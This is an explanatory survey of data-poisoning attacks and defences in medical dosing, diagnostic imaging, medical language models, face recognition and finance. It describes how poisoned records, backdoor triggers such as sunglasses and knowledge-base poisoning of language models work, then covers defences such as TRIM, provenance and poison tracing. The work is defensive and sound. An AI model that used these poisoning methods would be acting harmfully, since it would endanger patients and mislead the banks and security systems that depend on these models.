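Warfarin slows blood clotting, and the right dose varies widely between people. Too little leaves a patient at risk of a clot, and too much can cause dangerous bleeding. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) tested whether poisoned records could make a model recommend the wrong dose. They used a public dataset of 5,700 patients' records, which included demographic details, other medicines and variants of two relevant genes. They kept only patients whose blood clotted at a rate within the usual target range, so each recorded dose appeared to work.

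The model was a linear regression, which is much simpler than a deep network:

dose = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆₇x₁₆₇ + b

Each x is a fact about the patient, coded as a number from 0 to 1. Training chooses the weights w and the constant b to make the average squared error small. The researchers tested two common versions, ridge and LASSO, which penalise large weights in different ways. Squaring gives extreme records a lot of influence, because an error of 60 mg counts 36 times as much as one of 10 mg.

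To make a poisoned record, the attacker copied a random patient's record and replaced the dose with the highest or lowest in the data, whichever was farther from the real one. She then adjusted the dose and the patient's details step by step to increase the model's error on genuine patients. This is the same two-level problem as in image poisoning, but a linear model is simple enough to calculate the gradients exactly.

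The group trained on a third of its 1,400 records, so a poisoned share of 20% meant adding about 117 invented patients to about 467 genuine ones. The table shows how much the recommended doses changed.

| Share of patients | Their dose changed by at least (ridge) | Their dose changed by at least (LASSO) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32% | 37% |
| 75% | 88% | 93% |
| 50% | 151% | 139% |
| 25% | 274% | 224% |
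| 10% | 460% | 359% |

The paper's summary calls some of these figures averages, but they are minimum changes for the stated share of patients. A dose cannot fall by more than 100%, so any larger change must be an overdose or an impossible negative dose. With 8% of the data poisoned, or about 41 invented patients, half of the doses still changed by at least 75%.

The attacker did not need the developer's own records. When the researchers designed the poison using a substitute set of patients, it raised the model's error slightly more than the original attack had. The attacker still needed to know which patient details the model used and how the developer trained it.

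Damage this widespread would be obvious in any test on real patients. Jagielski and colleagues studied attacks that increase error for everyone and left attacks on particular patients to later work. A less noticeable attack might target a small group. Suppose five real patients have a rare gene variant and need 15 mg a week, and an attacker adds five fake patients with the same variant and a weekly dose of 60 mg. A model that learned a separate average for each variant would recommend 37.5 mg for that group, 2.5 times the correct dose, while other patients' doses stayed the same.

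### Whether a pharmacist would notice

Jagielski and colleagues describe their poisoned records as similar to genuine ones. This is partly true statistically, because every value stays within the range in the real data. However, they did not require the values to make medical sense together or ask a pharmacist to review them.

A pharmacist would probably accept many of the records individually, because some people need unusually high or low doses and she can't examine a patient whose record came from another hospital. But she might well question a very high dose for someone whose age and genes both suggest a low one. She would have more reason to be suspicious if she saw 117 such records together, especially if they came from one source.

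The dose is the label in this model, and the attacker chose it to mislead. An honest expert who knew the patient's details would usually have given a different dose, so these are not clean-label examples. The experiment is good evidence that false records can change treatment, but it doesn't show that correct records can do the same.

### The TRIM defence

The group also designed a defence called TRIM, which looks for a set of records that agree with each other:

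1. Estimate how many records are poisoned, and set aside that many at random.
2. Fit the model to the rest.
3. Measure how far every recorded dose, including those set aside, is from the model's prediction.
4. Keep the records with the smallest errors, set aside the others, and fit the model again.
5. Repeat until the error stops falling.

With TRIM, the ridge and LASSO models' error was within 1% of its level without poisoning, and the method took about 0.02 seconds on the warfarin data. Older methods for handling unusual data did much worse. In a test on house prices, Reject On Negative Impact, the defence that caught dictionary spam, made the error 18% higher than it was with no defence, because a single poisoned record rarely changes the model enough to be detected.

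TRIM needs an estimate of how many records are poisoned. If the estimate is too high, it also discards genuine patients' records, starting with those whose doses the model predicts worst. These patients may have rare genes or take unusual drug combinations, and a dosing model most needs examples of such cases. The attack in the tests was not designed to evade TRIM, so one that was might do better.

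*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) studied warfarin dosing again, with only 2% of the records poisoned. It measured the damage by the number of patients who still received an acceptable dose, which is more useful to a hospital than average error. Poisoning reduced that number, and a defence called iTrim prevented much of the drop.

### Diagnostic images and heart traces

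In *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, Gerhart and Iyangar (2025) poisoned pictures of skin lesions with Nightshade, a tool artists use against image generators. They took the pictures from ISIC 2020, which has more than 33,000, and trained a 50-layer network on five categories, one of them a cancer. Their charts show lower precision and recall after poisoning, meaning that the network raised more false alarms and missed more real cases.

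This is weak evidence for the wider argument. Gerhart and Iyangar don't report what share of the pictures they poisoned or whether the labels stayed correct. Ordinary tests would also detect a fall in precision and recall. They report that adversarial training reduced the success of evasion attacks by 58% and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 12%, but a hospital can't infer from these results how well the same training would protect it against poisoning.

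Abtahi and colleagues report success rates of 70% to 95% for attacks on the kinds of network that radiologists and pathologists use. They say the underlying experiments used versions of CIFAR and ImageNet, which contain everyday photographs, and some medical datasets. Results from everyday photographs may not carry over to scans. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, point out that chest X-rays look so alike that networks place them very close together in feature space.

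This closeness could help or hinder a clean-label attack. A smaller change might move a poisoned X-ray next to its target. But the target would also have many genuine, correctly labeled X-rays around it, which would make it harder for training to move the decision boundary past the target. Only experiments on scans can show which effect is stronger.

*Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (2020) demonstrates backdoor attacks on networks that read heart traces and brain-tumour scans. In the heart-trace attack, the trigger was meant to make the network classify an irregular heartbeat as normal. The researchers tried this attack on pictures of the trace and on the underlying measurements, which they cut into separate beats and rearranged as square images.

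Backdoors are easiest to plant with false labels, so these demonstrations alone don't support the case for clean-label poisoning. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024) review security in healthcare AI in *SoK* and describe the research as highly unbalanced, with some medical uses and kinds of attack studied much more than others. A device with no published attack against it may therefore never have been tested.

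To use a backdoor in a model that reads heart traces, an attacker would need to get the trigger into a patient's recording. An attacker who could do that by tampering with the monitor or editing the file could also replace the whole trace with a healthy one. A natural trigger, such as interference from a common type of pacemaker, would be more worrying because no one would have to add it.

### False statements in medical language models

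Language models learn some of their medical knowledge from the open web, where anyone can publish a false claim. In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues from neurosurgeon Eric Oermann's team at NYU Langone replaced 0.001% of a model's training tokens, the word fragments it learns from, with medical misinformation. In a training set of 100 billion tokens, that would be a million tokens, or 1,000 web pages of 1,000 tokens each.

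According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that describes the study, harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%. The poisoned models' scores on standard language benchmarks did not change, so a developer who relied on those scores would have no reason to suspect the model. The unchanged scores aren't surprising, since a benchmark that covers all of medicine may contain few or no questions about the poisoned subject.

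Unlike a correctly labelled picture, the false text in this experiment gives the model a false label. A language model learns to predict the next token, so the rest of each sentence acts as its label. If a web page claims that a safe vaccine causes a disease, the model learns from that false claim. A doctor who read the page could see the mistake, but the amount of text around it makes it hard to find. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* describes expert screening of whole training sets as impractical and too expensive.

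Alber and colleagues therefore screened the model's answers instead. They used biomedical knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between terms, such as a drug and the disease it treats. Software can flag any claim in an answer that these links don't support. The review reports that the screen caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. These figures imply that about one flag in five was a false alarm.

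This defence works whether the false claim came from an attacker or an honest mistake, and it doesn't require anyone to find the poisoned text. But the graph must be complete and up to date, or a true statement about a new drug might trigger a false alarm. The defence can also miss an answer that leaves out an important warning but contains no false claim.

An attacker can also mislead a medical system without affecting its training, by planting entries in a database that the system searches before it answers. In *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?*, Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2025) planted misleading pairs of X-rays and reports. At a poisoning level of 35%, the F1 score of LLaVA-Med, a medical model, fell from 58.0 to 47.1. Yang and colleagues needed a poisoning level of less than 1%. In one test, they reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on true-or-false questions about chest X-rays from about 90%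 to 78%, which was still higher than the 67% it scored without a database.

### Patients who follow a script

One of Abtahi and colleagues' scenarios would be harder to stop with a knowledge graph. An attacker pays 200 to 500 people to visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and describe symptoms from a script. They might report unusual heart symptoms, for example, but dismiss them as stress and mention a recent change of diet. Software that takes notes for the doctor records what they say, and the health system later trains its diagnostic models on the notes. At $100 to $400 a person, the payments would cost $20,000 to $200,000 in total.

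The notes would accurately record what the patients said, and the doctors would diagnose them honestly. The scenario therefore resembles clean-label poisoning, except that nobody edits any files and the diagnosis would be wrong for a patient who really had the symptoms. Abtahi and colleagues call the attack novel and have low confidence in their assessment of it. They expect the false visits to make up less than 0.1% of the data, but nobody has shown that so few would be enough. Doctors would also order tests for worrying heart symptoms, and normal results would enter the record. Hundreds of paid participants would have to keep the secret.

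### When a clinician checks the output

A clinician is more likely to catch a large error than a small one. The unpoisoned warfarin model recommended 52.5 mg a week or less for 90% of patients. If poisoning raised a patient's weekly dose by 139%, from 30 mg to about 72 mg, a pharmacist would probably question it. A 30% increase would bring the dose to 39 mg, which is normal for many patients but could be too much for this one. Regular blood tests should reveal the mistake, but the patient might bleed before then.

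When an insulin pump adjusts doses automatically, nobody has a chance to question each one. The pump's vulnerability to data poisoning depends partly on whose data it learns from. Jagielski and colleagues warn that someone who controls a few patients' devices could send false sensor readings to a model used to treat many others. A pump that learned only from its own wearer's data would avoid that risk, and a fixed dose limit would reduce the harm from a bad model whatever the cause.

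A radiologist who examines every scan before seeing the software's answer may find a tumour that the software missed. If the software decides which scans to pass on, a radiologist may never see that tumour. Even a radiologist who corrects the error may treat it as an isolated mistake, unless the hospital records such corrections and compares them across patients.

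## Face recognition and finance, where the people judged supply the data

In Abtahi and colleagues' scenario, an attacker pays hundreds of people to describe false symptoms to their doctors. Face-recognition systems and financial models already collect data from people with an interest in the outcome. Employees submit their own photographs for a door camera, and banks retrain their models on records generated by borrowers, card customers and traders. Someone else usually labels this data honestly, so a person who would gain from a particular mistake by the model can contribute correctly labelled examples without breaking into any system.

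In face recognition, an employee can't change the correct label for a photograph of their face, but in finance, a borrower can influence the label on a loan by deciding whether to repay it.

### An employee's altered photograph

In the University of Maryland's example, an employee gains "back-door control" of her company's access system by submitting a poisoned photo. With feature collision, that control would be limited to pulling the target into the class named on the photo's label. Suppose Alice alters a photo of herself so that the network places it near photos of Bob, who doesn't work there. The company correctly labels the photo "Alice" and trains on it. The network may then recognise Bob as Alice and let him in.

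Alice couldn't use her own photograph to pass as her director. She would have to alter a picture of the director so that the network matched it to her face, then get the company to use that picture. An employee who submits only her own picture can therefore let someone else use her access, but she can't gain more access herself. The entry log would also show Alice's name whenever Bob came in.

The example is hypothetical, and the experiments by Shafahi and colleagues didn't use faces. Feature collision may also fail on the new picture the camera takes of Bob.

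### Training a recogniser and enrolling a face

The example also assumes that the company trains a network on its employees' photographs, but a door system doesn't need to do this. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which the network is already trained when people enrol. The system finds and straightens the face in a new employee's picture, computes its features and stores them in a database. At the door, it computes the features of a new picture and looks for a stored entry whose cosine similarity to them exceeds a set threshold. Enrolling a face adds an entry to the database but doesn't change the network's weights, so a picture designed to move a decision boundary during training has no effect on them.

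An altered picture can still do harm as a database entry. Suppose the features are two numbers and the similarity threshold is 0.9. Alice's ordinary photograph gives (1, 0) and Bob's gives (0.8, 0.6). Their similarity is 0.8, so the system rejects Bob. If Alice enrols an altered photograph with features (0.96, 0.28), her similarity to it is 0.96 and Bob's is about 0.94, so the system accepts both. Researchers call this face morphing. It isn't data poisoning in the sense used here, and the company can undo it by deleting the entry.

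Chen, Shen and colleagues developed a broader attack of this kind. An insider enrols while wearing a specially designed patch, and anyone who later wears the same patch can match the stored entry. They tested it on six recognition models, five commercial services and three devices, with success rates of up to 100%. They consider poisoning the training data "far from feasible" by comparison, because outsiders rarely have access to it. The comparison makes their own attack look better, but the reasoning holds for any company that buys a finished recogniser.

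Some systems update a person's stored entry after enrolment, using later photographs to keep up with ageing and other changes. *Biometric Backdoors* (2019) describes an attack on this process. The system accepts a new photograph only if it is similar enough to the current entry, but an attacker can design pictures that pass this test and corrupt the entry without changing the network. The paper also proposes a way to detect the attack and examines how well it can do so without blocking genuine updates.

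### Sunglasses, stickers and earrings

Researchers have also poisoned recognisers during training, mostly with false labels. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, used about 600,000 pictures of 1,283 people. They made five slightly noisy copies of one person's photograph and labelled them with another person's name. In all ten trials, the network gave that wrong name to the original photograph and to 20 new noisy copies. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed within about 0.3 percentage points of the clean network's 97.8%. These results show that the network memorised the photograph, but not that it would misidentify the person in a different one.

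Their backdoor used sunglasses as a trigger. The group pasted a picture of sunglasses onto 57 faces and labelled all of them with the target's name. The network then identified about 90% of other people as the target when the same glasses were pasted onto their faces. The 57 pictures made up less than 0.01% of the data, but the average person in the collection had around 470 pictures, so the 57 would have been about a tenth of the pictures under a typical name.

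Real glasses worked less consistently. The group photographed five people wearing them, each from five angles. With 40 poisoned examples, two of the five fooled the network in every picture when they wore sunglasses. The other three still failed in some pictures with 200 poisoned examples. Reading glasses were less effective.

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, ran a larger test, with 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers who wore seven everyday objects. They too gave the poisoned photographs false labels. In one experiment, they poisoned a quarter of all the training data. In another, they added the volunteers' photographs to those of 65 public figures, poisoned a quarter of the volunteers' photographs and labelled these as one of the public figures.

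| Object worn | Success with a quarter of all data poisoned | Success when the attacker supplied 10 of 75 people |
|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 100% | 100% |
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 85% |
| Temporary tattoo, filled in | 99% | 99% |
| Temporary tattoo, outline | 99% | 97% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% |
| White tape | 98% | 68% |
| Earrings | 69% | Not reported |

Earrings are the trigger a guard is least likely to question, but they were also the least effective. Wenger and colleagues found that the network relied most on the middle of the face. When they digitally moved the earrings onto the face, the attack's success rate rose to 99%, and when they moved the sunglasses off it, the rate fell to 81%. An attacker at a staffed desk therefore has to put the trigger where the guard is also likely to look, although small stickers and temporary tattoos may still seem innocent.

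The false labels in these experiments might be harder to notice than false labels on animals. A reviewer can see that a fish isn't a dog, but can't tell whether a stranger's name is right without another picture of that person. An attacker therefore gains less from keeping the labels correct in face recognition than in most image tasks. A developer could still compare the pictures under each name, by eye or with a trusted recogniser, and should notice if they show several different people.

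The spectral signatures filter, which looks for unusual features, found only 41% to 45% of Wenger and colleagues' poisoned pictures. When the researchers removed those pictures and retrained the network, the attack's success rate fell by less than two percentage points. They suggest that real objects are harder to pick out than digital patterns because clean pictures already contain similar things.

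Recent work covers more of the face recognition system. Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems*, tested 20 combinations of components against 15 attacks and found that a backdoor in a single component could let an attacker bypass the whole system. One attack shifts the points that a detector uses to locate facial features. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) targets the separate check that a camera is looking at a live face rather than, for example, a photograph. If that check accepts a picture of an authorised person, a recogniser trained on clean data gives no protection.

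*From Detection to Correction* (2025) describes an attacker who adds plausible cosmetic changes to faces but keeps the true labels. It assumes the attacker can write to the training data. Someone with that access could often change the labels too, so the restriction to true labels matters mainly if another person checks the labels afterwards.

### People who disappear from camera footage

A surveillance system has to detect a person before it can recognise them. *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022) describes a backdoor that makes a person detector miss anyone in a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear. The researchers filmed volunteers in various shirts and drew a box around every person in the training pictures except the one wearing that shirt. The missing box is a false label because it marks the person's location as empty.

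Someone who simply wore the shirt in front of a camera would help the detector learn to recognize people wearing it, because honest annotators would draw a box around her in the training pictures. She could supply as much footage as she liked, but it wouldn't help her evade detection if it was labeled accurately.

*TransCAB* (2022) hides the poisoning from annotators with the image-shrinking trick that Han, Yang and colleagues used against lane detectors. The full-size picture has a correct box around every person, but the shrunken version shows someone in the trigger shirt without a box. With 0.14% of the training pictures poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in real scenes. As with the lane attack, a developer could see the change by looking at the shrunken pictures.

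*BadDet+* (2026) cites earlier findings that attacks designed with synthetic triggers work poorly with physical ones. One reason is that a trigger can fail when it isn't where it was in the training pictures. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on pictures with a trigger in the top-left corner, then moved the trigger to 144 positions across the image. The attack succeeded only about 4% of the time on average. To overcome this, they used a mug as the trigger and added it to the training pictures at many sizes, positions and viewing angles. Their attack also changes the labels, so an attacker couldn't do it just by walking past a camera with a mug.

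*CIS-BA* (2025) describes research on backdoors in object detectors as in its early stages. It mentions work that made detectors miss objects without using false labels in the training data. However, these experiments concern attackers who can prepare training files, not people whom a camera happens to record.

### Labels that arrive after the event

In finance, the label often comes from a later event. A credit model's label may be whether the borrower defaulted, which lenders often define as falling 90 days behind on payments. A fraud model's label may be whether there was a chargeback, which happens when a cardholder disputes a payment and the bank reverses it. A trading model may learn from the price a minute or a day later. The person who supplies the example can influence all of these events, so their real behaviour can produce a misleading example with a correct label.

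Suppose a lender offers small loans widely but large loans only to groups with a default rate below 8%. Among its 20,000 past borrowers, 200 share an unusual combination of occupation and reason for borrowing, and 20 of them defaulted (10%). An attacker arranges for 100 more people with that combination to take small loans and repay them. The group's default rate falls to 20 in 300, or 6.7%. If the lender retrains its model on these records, other accomplices with the same combination could qualify for large loans they don't intend to repay.

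Every record in this example is genuine, with no altered files or hidden patterns, and an honest expert would label each added loan "repaid". Fraudsters already build good credit records before borrowing heavily and disappearing. Those records mainly help the fraudsters themselves, whereas the records in this example also change how the lender treats other people.

Someone could poison a fraud model in a similar way by making unusual purchases with her own cards and never disputing them. The bank would correctly record the purchases as legitimate, and the retrained model may then fail to flag the same pattern on a stolen card. Disputing genuine purchases from a rival's shop would instead make the model more likely to flag purchases there, but that attack would create false labels.

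In a market, one trader can influence both a training example and its label. She might place a distinctive series of orders (the example) and then buy enough shares to push up the price (the label). A model trained on this data may learn to predict a rise after such orders and buy the next time they appear, while she sells. But other traders also affect the price, and repeatedly moving the price of a heavily traded share would be expensive. Market manipulation is illegal, and exchanges record who placed each order.

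These routes are plausible, but there is much less experimental evidence for them than for attacks on images. Jagielski and colleagues applied the method they used on warfarin doses to a simple model that predicts the interest rate on a loan. The attacker added loan records with false rates, which made the model's predictions less accurate. Lenders normally set the rate, so this result doesn't show that borrowers could mislead the model through their own behaviour.

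Srivastava, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) warn in *Data Poisoning Attacks in the Training Phase of Machine Learning Models* that poisoning could make banks accept fraudulent payments, approve risky loans or trade at the wrong time. They illustrate 17 kinds of attack, all with records of breast-cancer cells. Their review is a useful list of possible harms, but it includes no experiment on a financial model.

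### Whether the attack would pay

Poisoned financial records cost money to create. If interest and fees come to $100 on each $1,000 loan, the 100 small loans in the example would cost the attacker $10,000. She would also need 100 people or false identities that pass the lender's checks. With those, she could instead default on the small loans and keep $100,000. Poisoning is worth the extra trouble only if the later loans are much larger and the lender's model changes as she expects.

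She may also have to wait a year or more for the repayments to enter the training data, without knowing when the lender will retrain or which facts its model uses. The cost is therefore a strong objection to the credit attack. It is a weaker objection to an attack through card payments, because the attacker keeps whatever she buys, and to an attack by a large trading firm, which would be placing many orders anyway.

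Lenders also monitor their models for drift, meaning a change in the customers or in how they behave. A common measure is the population stability index, which compares each group's share of customers before and after:

PSI = sum over groups of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

In the example, the unusual group grows from 1% of borrowers to about 1.5%. If the lender divides borrowers into this group and everyone else, the index is about 0.002. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.1 count as stable, so the change wouldn't raise an alarm. A lender that looked at the group separately would see that it had grown by half, but might attribute the growth to advertising.

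Monitoring works better once the large loans start to default, because the lender can then compare the group's predicted default rate with the actual one and stop lending to the group. The lender will have lost some money by then, but a cap on total lending to any small group would limit the loss even if nobody identified the poisoned records. Fraud teams usually learn sooner whether a payment was fraudulent, because a cardholder may dispute it within weeks.

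### Refused customers, shared models and mistaken identity

Most of this harm is financial, and much of it is reversible, which is a good reason not to put a credit model in the same category as a car's brakes. A bank can refund a stolen payment or reconsider a loan application, but it has to discover the mistake first. When a model wrongly refuses a loan, the bank never gets a repayment record that would reveal the error. An applicant who loses a home because of that refusal may not get it back.

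Ordinary fraud can cause the same problem unintentionally. Suppose 200 people in a small group have loans and ten default, a rate of 5%. If 20 fraudsters with similar details then borrow and disappear, the rate rises to 30 in 220, or about 14%. A retrained model may start refusing honest members of the group. The lender needs to correct the data whether or not the harm was intended, and its existing fraud controls would help in both cases.

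Errors become more serious when many banks share a model or a source of data. Suppose a planted pattern has a 5% chance of fooling each of ten banks' fraud models. If the models fail independently, the chance that it fools all ten is about one in ten trillion. If the banks use the same model, the chance is 5%. The pattern fools an average of 0.5 banks in both cases, but only the shared model creates a substantial risk that all ten will lose money together. Banks that retrain the shared model on their own customers' records would reduce that risk.

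In trading, errors shared by many firms' models could affect people unconnected to those models. If the models sell at the same time, the price may fall for everyone, and completed trades are hard to undo. Hershkovitz includes financial monitoring among the functions that poisoning could compromise, and warns that a planted fault could stay inactive until a crisis. This is a reasonable concern for models trained on few past crises, though an attacker would have to predict what the next crisis would look like in the data.

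A false face match can do harm that money doesn't repair. At an airport, for example, it might lead officers to detain an innocent traveller before anyone checks the system. To cause a false match by poisoning, an attacker would have to influence the recogniser's training. None of the face experiments described above shows this working on new photographs of a person when no trigger is present.

Staff may not recognise such a fault as an attack, because face-recognition systems often make mistakes anyway. In Chen, Shen and colleagues' survey, 35 of 73 users said that a system had mistaken them for someone else. These were volunteers' recollections, so the figure isn't an error rate. An officer who compares the traveller with the matched photograph may still catch a poisoned match more easily than an ordinary error, because ordinary errors often involve people who look alike, whereas poisoning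 could match two people who look nothing like each other. An automatic gate without an officer lacks this check.

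## Safeguards before and after deployment

Human reviewers and automated filters both miss clean-label poisoning, so a developer has to assume that some of it may reach the model. The remaining safeguards are to control where the data come from, test the most important cases, and prepare to repair the model after a failure.

### Before training

Provenance is the record of where a training example came from and who has changed it since. For a chest X-ray, it might include the hospital, the scanner, the date, the person who supplied the label and any software that resized the file. If the developer later has reason to distrust one supplier, the record shows which examples to remove, though it doesn't stop anyone from submitting a poisoned scan.

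Cryptographic hashes can show whether a file has changed since it arrived, but not whether it was harmless when it arrived. The developer should store the hashes on a separate system and check them again just before training, because an attacker can break into a server after the developer has filtered the data but before training starts (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022, *Poison Forensics*).

A supplier can digitally sign a file with a secret key, and anyone can check that the signature came from that key. This stops an outsider from posing as the supplier, but it doesn't stop a dishonest employee from signing poisoned files.

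Limiting how much training data each contributor can supply makes larger attacks harder. If an attack needs 500 poisoned pictures and the developer accepts at most 50 from any contributor, the attacker needs ten accounts or accomplices. She would struggle to find ten accomplices among a group of hospitals, but could easily open ten accounts on a public website. The limit doesn't prevent an attack that needs only one picture.

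A percentage limit can allow too many examples in a large data set. A limit of 0.1% allows 50 examples in a set of 50,000 but 10,000 in a set of ten million. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a backdoor in a language model. In ImageNet, 0.1% of the pictures is about the size of a whole class. A developer should therefore set the limit as a number of examples and apply it separately to each class or subject.

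The developer also needs a small trusted set of examples that its own staff gather and check, and never use for training. Filters and tests can then compare suspect data with examples that are probably clean. The trusted set needs stricter protection than the rest of the data, because a few bad examples can do a lot of damage. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoored models, describes a repair method that uses 300 clean reference pictures. The method worked less well when five of the 300 were poisoned.

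### Before release

A model can have high average accuracy and still fail on a single target, so developers should also list the inputs on which an error would do the most harm and test each kind separately. These might include stop signs and pedestrians at night for a car, and each rare cancer for a model that reads medical scans. If the model makes no mistakes on n independent examples of one kind, the developer can be 95% confident that its error rate on similar examples is below about 3/n, or 1% for 300 examples.

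The guarantee covers only examples like those in the test. Testing on three hundred ordinary stop signs cannot reveal a fault that appears only when a sign has a yellow sticker. Testers can add stickers, traffic cones or sunglasses to their pictures, but they will find a trigger only if they guess it. To detect an attack without a trigger, they need to include the target itself in the test. A company could test its door camera on new photographs of all 200 employees, but an airport can't test its cameras on every traveller's face.

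A second model can independently check the first if the two don't share training data, labels or a pre-trained network, since any shared part could give both the same fault. The models will sometimes disagree even when neither has been poisoned. If they disagree on 2% of a hospital's 1,000 daily scans, a radiologist would have 20 extra scans to examine each day, which is manageable. A car that braked at every disagreement would be dangerous, so a second model is more useful to carmakers for tests on recorded drives than on the road.

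### After release

Monitoring has to preserve enough evidence to investigate failures later. The developer should store the input, the model's answer and the model version, at least for errors and near misses. Without the exact input, investigators may be unable to reproduce an error that affects only one picture. They also need an unchanged copy of the training data, though in medicine privacy rules may limit what the developer can keep.

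Before releasing an update, the developer can run the old and new versions on the same stored inputs. If the answers differ on 0.5% of 100,000 inputs, engineers have 500 cases to review. If the new version was poisoned to misjudge one of the stored inputs, that input would be among the cases, since the old version got it right. Releasing the update to a small group of users first limits how many people a missed fault can affect.

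If a fault appears, the quickest response is usually to roll back to an earlier version of the model. Provenance records can help the developer choose a version that predates the poisoning, though it may lack later safety improvements. If the model retrains automatically, the developer also has to stop it from relearning the fault from the same data.

### Tracing a failure to its cause

Shan, who also led the work on Nightshade, and his colleagues designed a method to find the poisoned examples behind one known error. It works by elimination:

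1. Collect the input, the wrong answer, the model and all its training data.
2. Estimate how each training example affects the model's parameters, and group examples with similar effects.
3. Make the model approximately forget one group. If this doesn't weaken the wrong answer, treat the group as innocent and set it aside.
4. Regroup the remaining examples and repeat until no innocent group remains.

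In tests with the bullseye polytope attack on CIFAR-10, the average loss for the wrong answer was 0.61, or a probability of about 54%. The loss fell to 0.39 (68%) after the network unlearned a clean group of training data, and rose to 8.81 (less than 0.02%) after it unlearned a poisoned group.

The method found 96.8% of the CIFAR-10 pictures poisoned by gradient matching, and 99.7% of the pictures it flagged were poisoned. It took 21 minutes on one graphics processor. It performed similarly on ImageNet but took over three hours. A version of Deep k-NN adapted for the same job found only 54% of the poisoned pictures on CIFAR-10, and about half of the pictures it flagged were clean.

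Influence functions, which estimate the effect of one example at a time, did worse than the group method even on a simple backdoor. On ImageNet, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four processors. Shan and colleagues explain that poisoned examples work together, so each one alone may have little measurable effect.

The method was also tested against attackers who knew about it. One attacker made her poisoned pictures more like clean ones to avoid being traced. With this change, the bullseye attack's success rate fell from 86% to 9%, and the method still found 95% of the poison.

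The method can also help investigators decide whether poisoning caused an error. Making a model forget any large part of its training data tends to disrupt an evasion attack or an ordinary mistake, so no group of data can be ruled out as the cause. In tests on 2,000 evasion inputs and 500 ordinary errors, the method never wrongly identified poisoning as the cause. This partly answers the concern that developers cannot distinguish an attack from an accidental fault, though the method can be used only after someone has noticed the error.

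A wrong result could lead a developer to accuse an innocent supplier. Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker might create an error that the method would trace to someone else's data. They want reliable provenance records and human confirmation before anyone assigns blame.

Researchers have since applied tracing to other kinds of model. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a search for 250 backdoor examples among 5,000 used to fine-tune a language model. Its method, which uses the model's internal representations, identified them almost perfectly, while methods based on gradients alone did poorly. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) reports that influence-based methods also had difficulty with a CIFAR-10 backdoor. Both tests used poisoned examples with false answers or labels, so they don't show how well the newer methods trace clean-label attacks.

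In federated learning, the server has no training examples to search. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) instead describes how to trace an error to the participants who caused it.

A successful trace could also supply the confirmed poisoned pictures that Han and colleagues need for their SAGE filter.

### Removing the poison

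The surest repair is to delete the poisoned examples and retrain from the beginning. Retraining a large model can be expensive, so researchers have developed machine unlearning, which is meant to remove the effect of chosen examples by adjusting the finished model. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods. None consistently matched retraining, even when given the exact set of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing used in the original training.

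The table shows some of their results for an attack that lowers overall accuracy, with 1,250 poisoned pictures in CIFAR-10.

| What the developer does | Test accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.6% |
| Retrains without the poisoned pictures | 89.2% |
| Continues training on clean pictures | 86.7% |
| Retrains only the last layers | 43.3% |
| Reverses the training steps for the poisoned pictures | 10%, the same as guessing |

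Further training on clean pictures worked fairly well here, but it usually failed to remove gradient-matching attacks on chosen targets. Ordinary accuracy stayed high, so a developer who checked only accuracy might think the repair had worked. Reversing the training steps ruined the network in the table, but it reduced the targeted attack's success on an image network. It didn't help in the same way with GPT-2, a language model.

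Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for these failures. Poisoned examples move the parameters farther than the same number of clean ones, so a short repair may not move them back far enough. Poisoned examples may also move the parameters in a direction that clean examples hardly affect. Suppose a model's two weights would be (2, 1) without poison but are (2, 4) with it. If training on clean data changes only the first weight, it will never bring the second back to 1. The group found support for both explanations in simple linear models, which is indirect evidence about deep networks.

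A common privacy test can also give false reassurance. It checks whether a model still responds to a deleted example as it does to training examples. Most of the unlearning methods did well on this test. Pawelczyk's group then ran a stricter test, adding random noise to some training examples and keeping a record of it. After unlearning, the models' gradients still showed traces of that noise.

A developer may know only some of the poisoned examples. If a trace finds 97% of 500 poisoned examples, 15 remain, which could still be enough for some attacks on reused networks. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that retraining can bring back a backdoor through the poison nobody found. Their method works from a partial list of poisoned examples and lowered accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for the method it builds on.

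Saved copies of a partly trained model can reduce the retraining needed for an exact repair. *Physics-Aware Machine Unlearning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes restoring the copy from just before an attack and repeating the later training with clean data. If the poison arrived after 80 of 100 equal passes, the developer repeats only the last 20. If it was in the data from the start, the developer repeats all 100. To choose the right copy, the developer has to know when the poison arrived.

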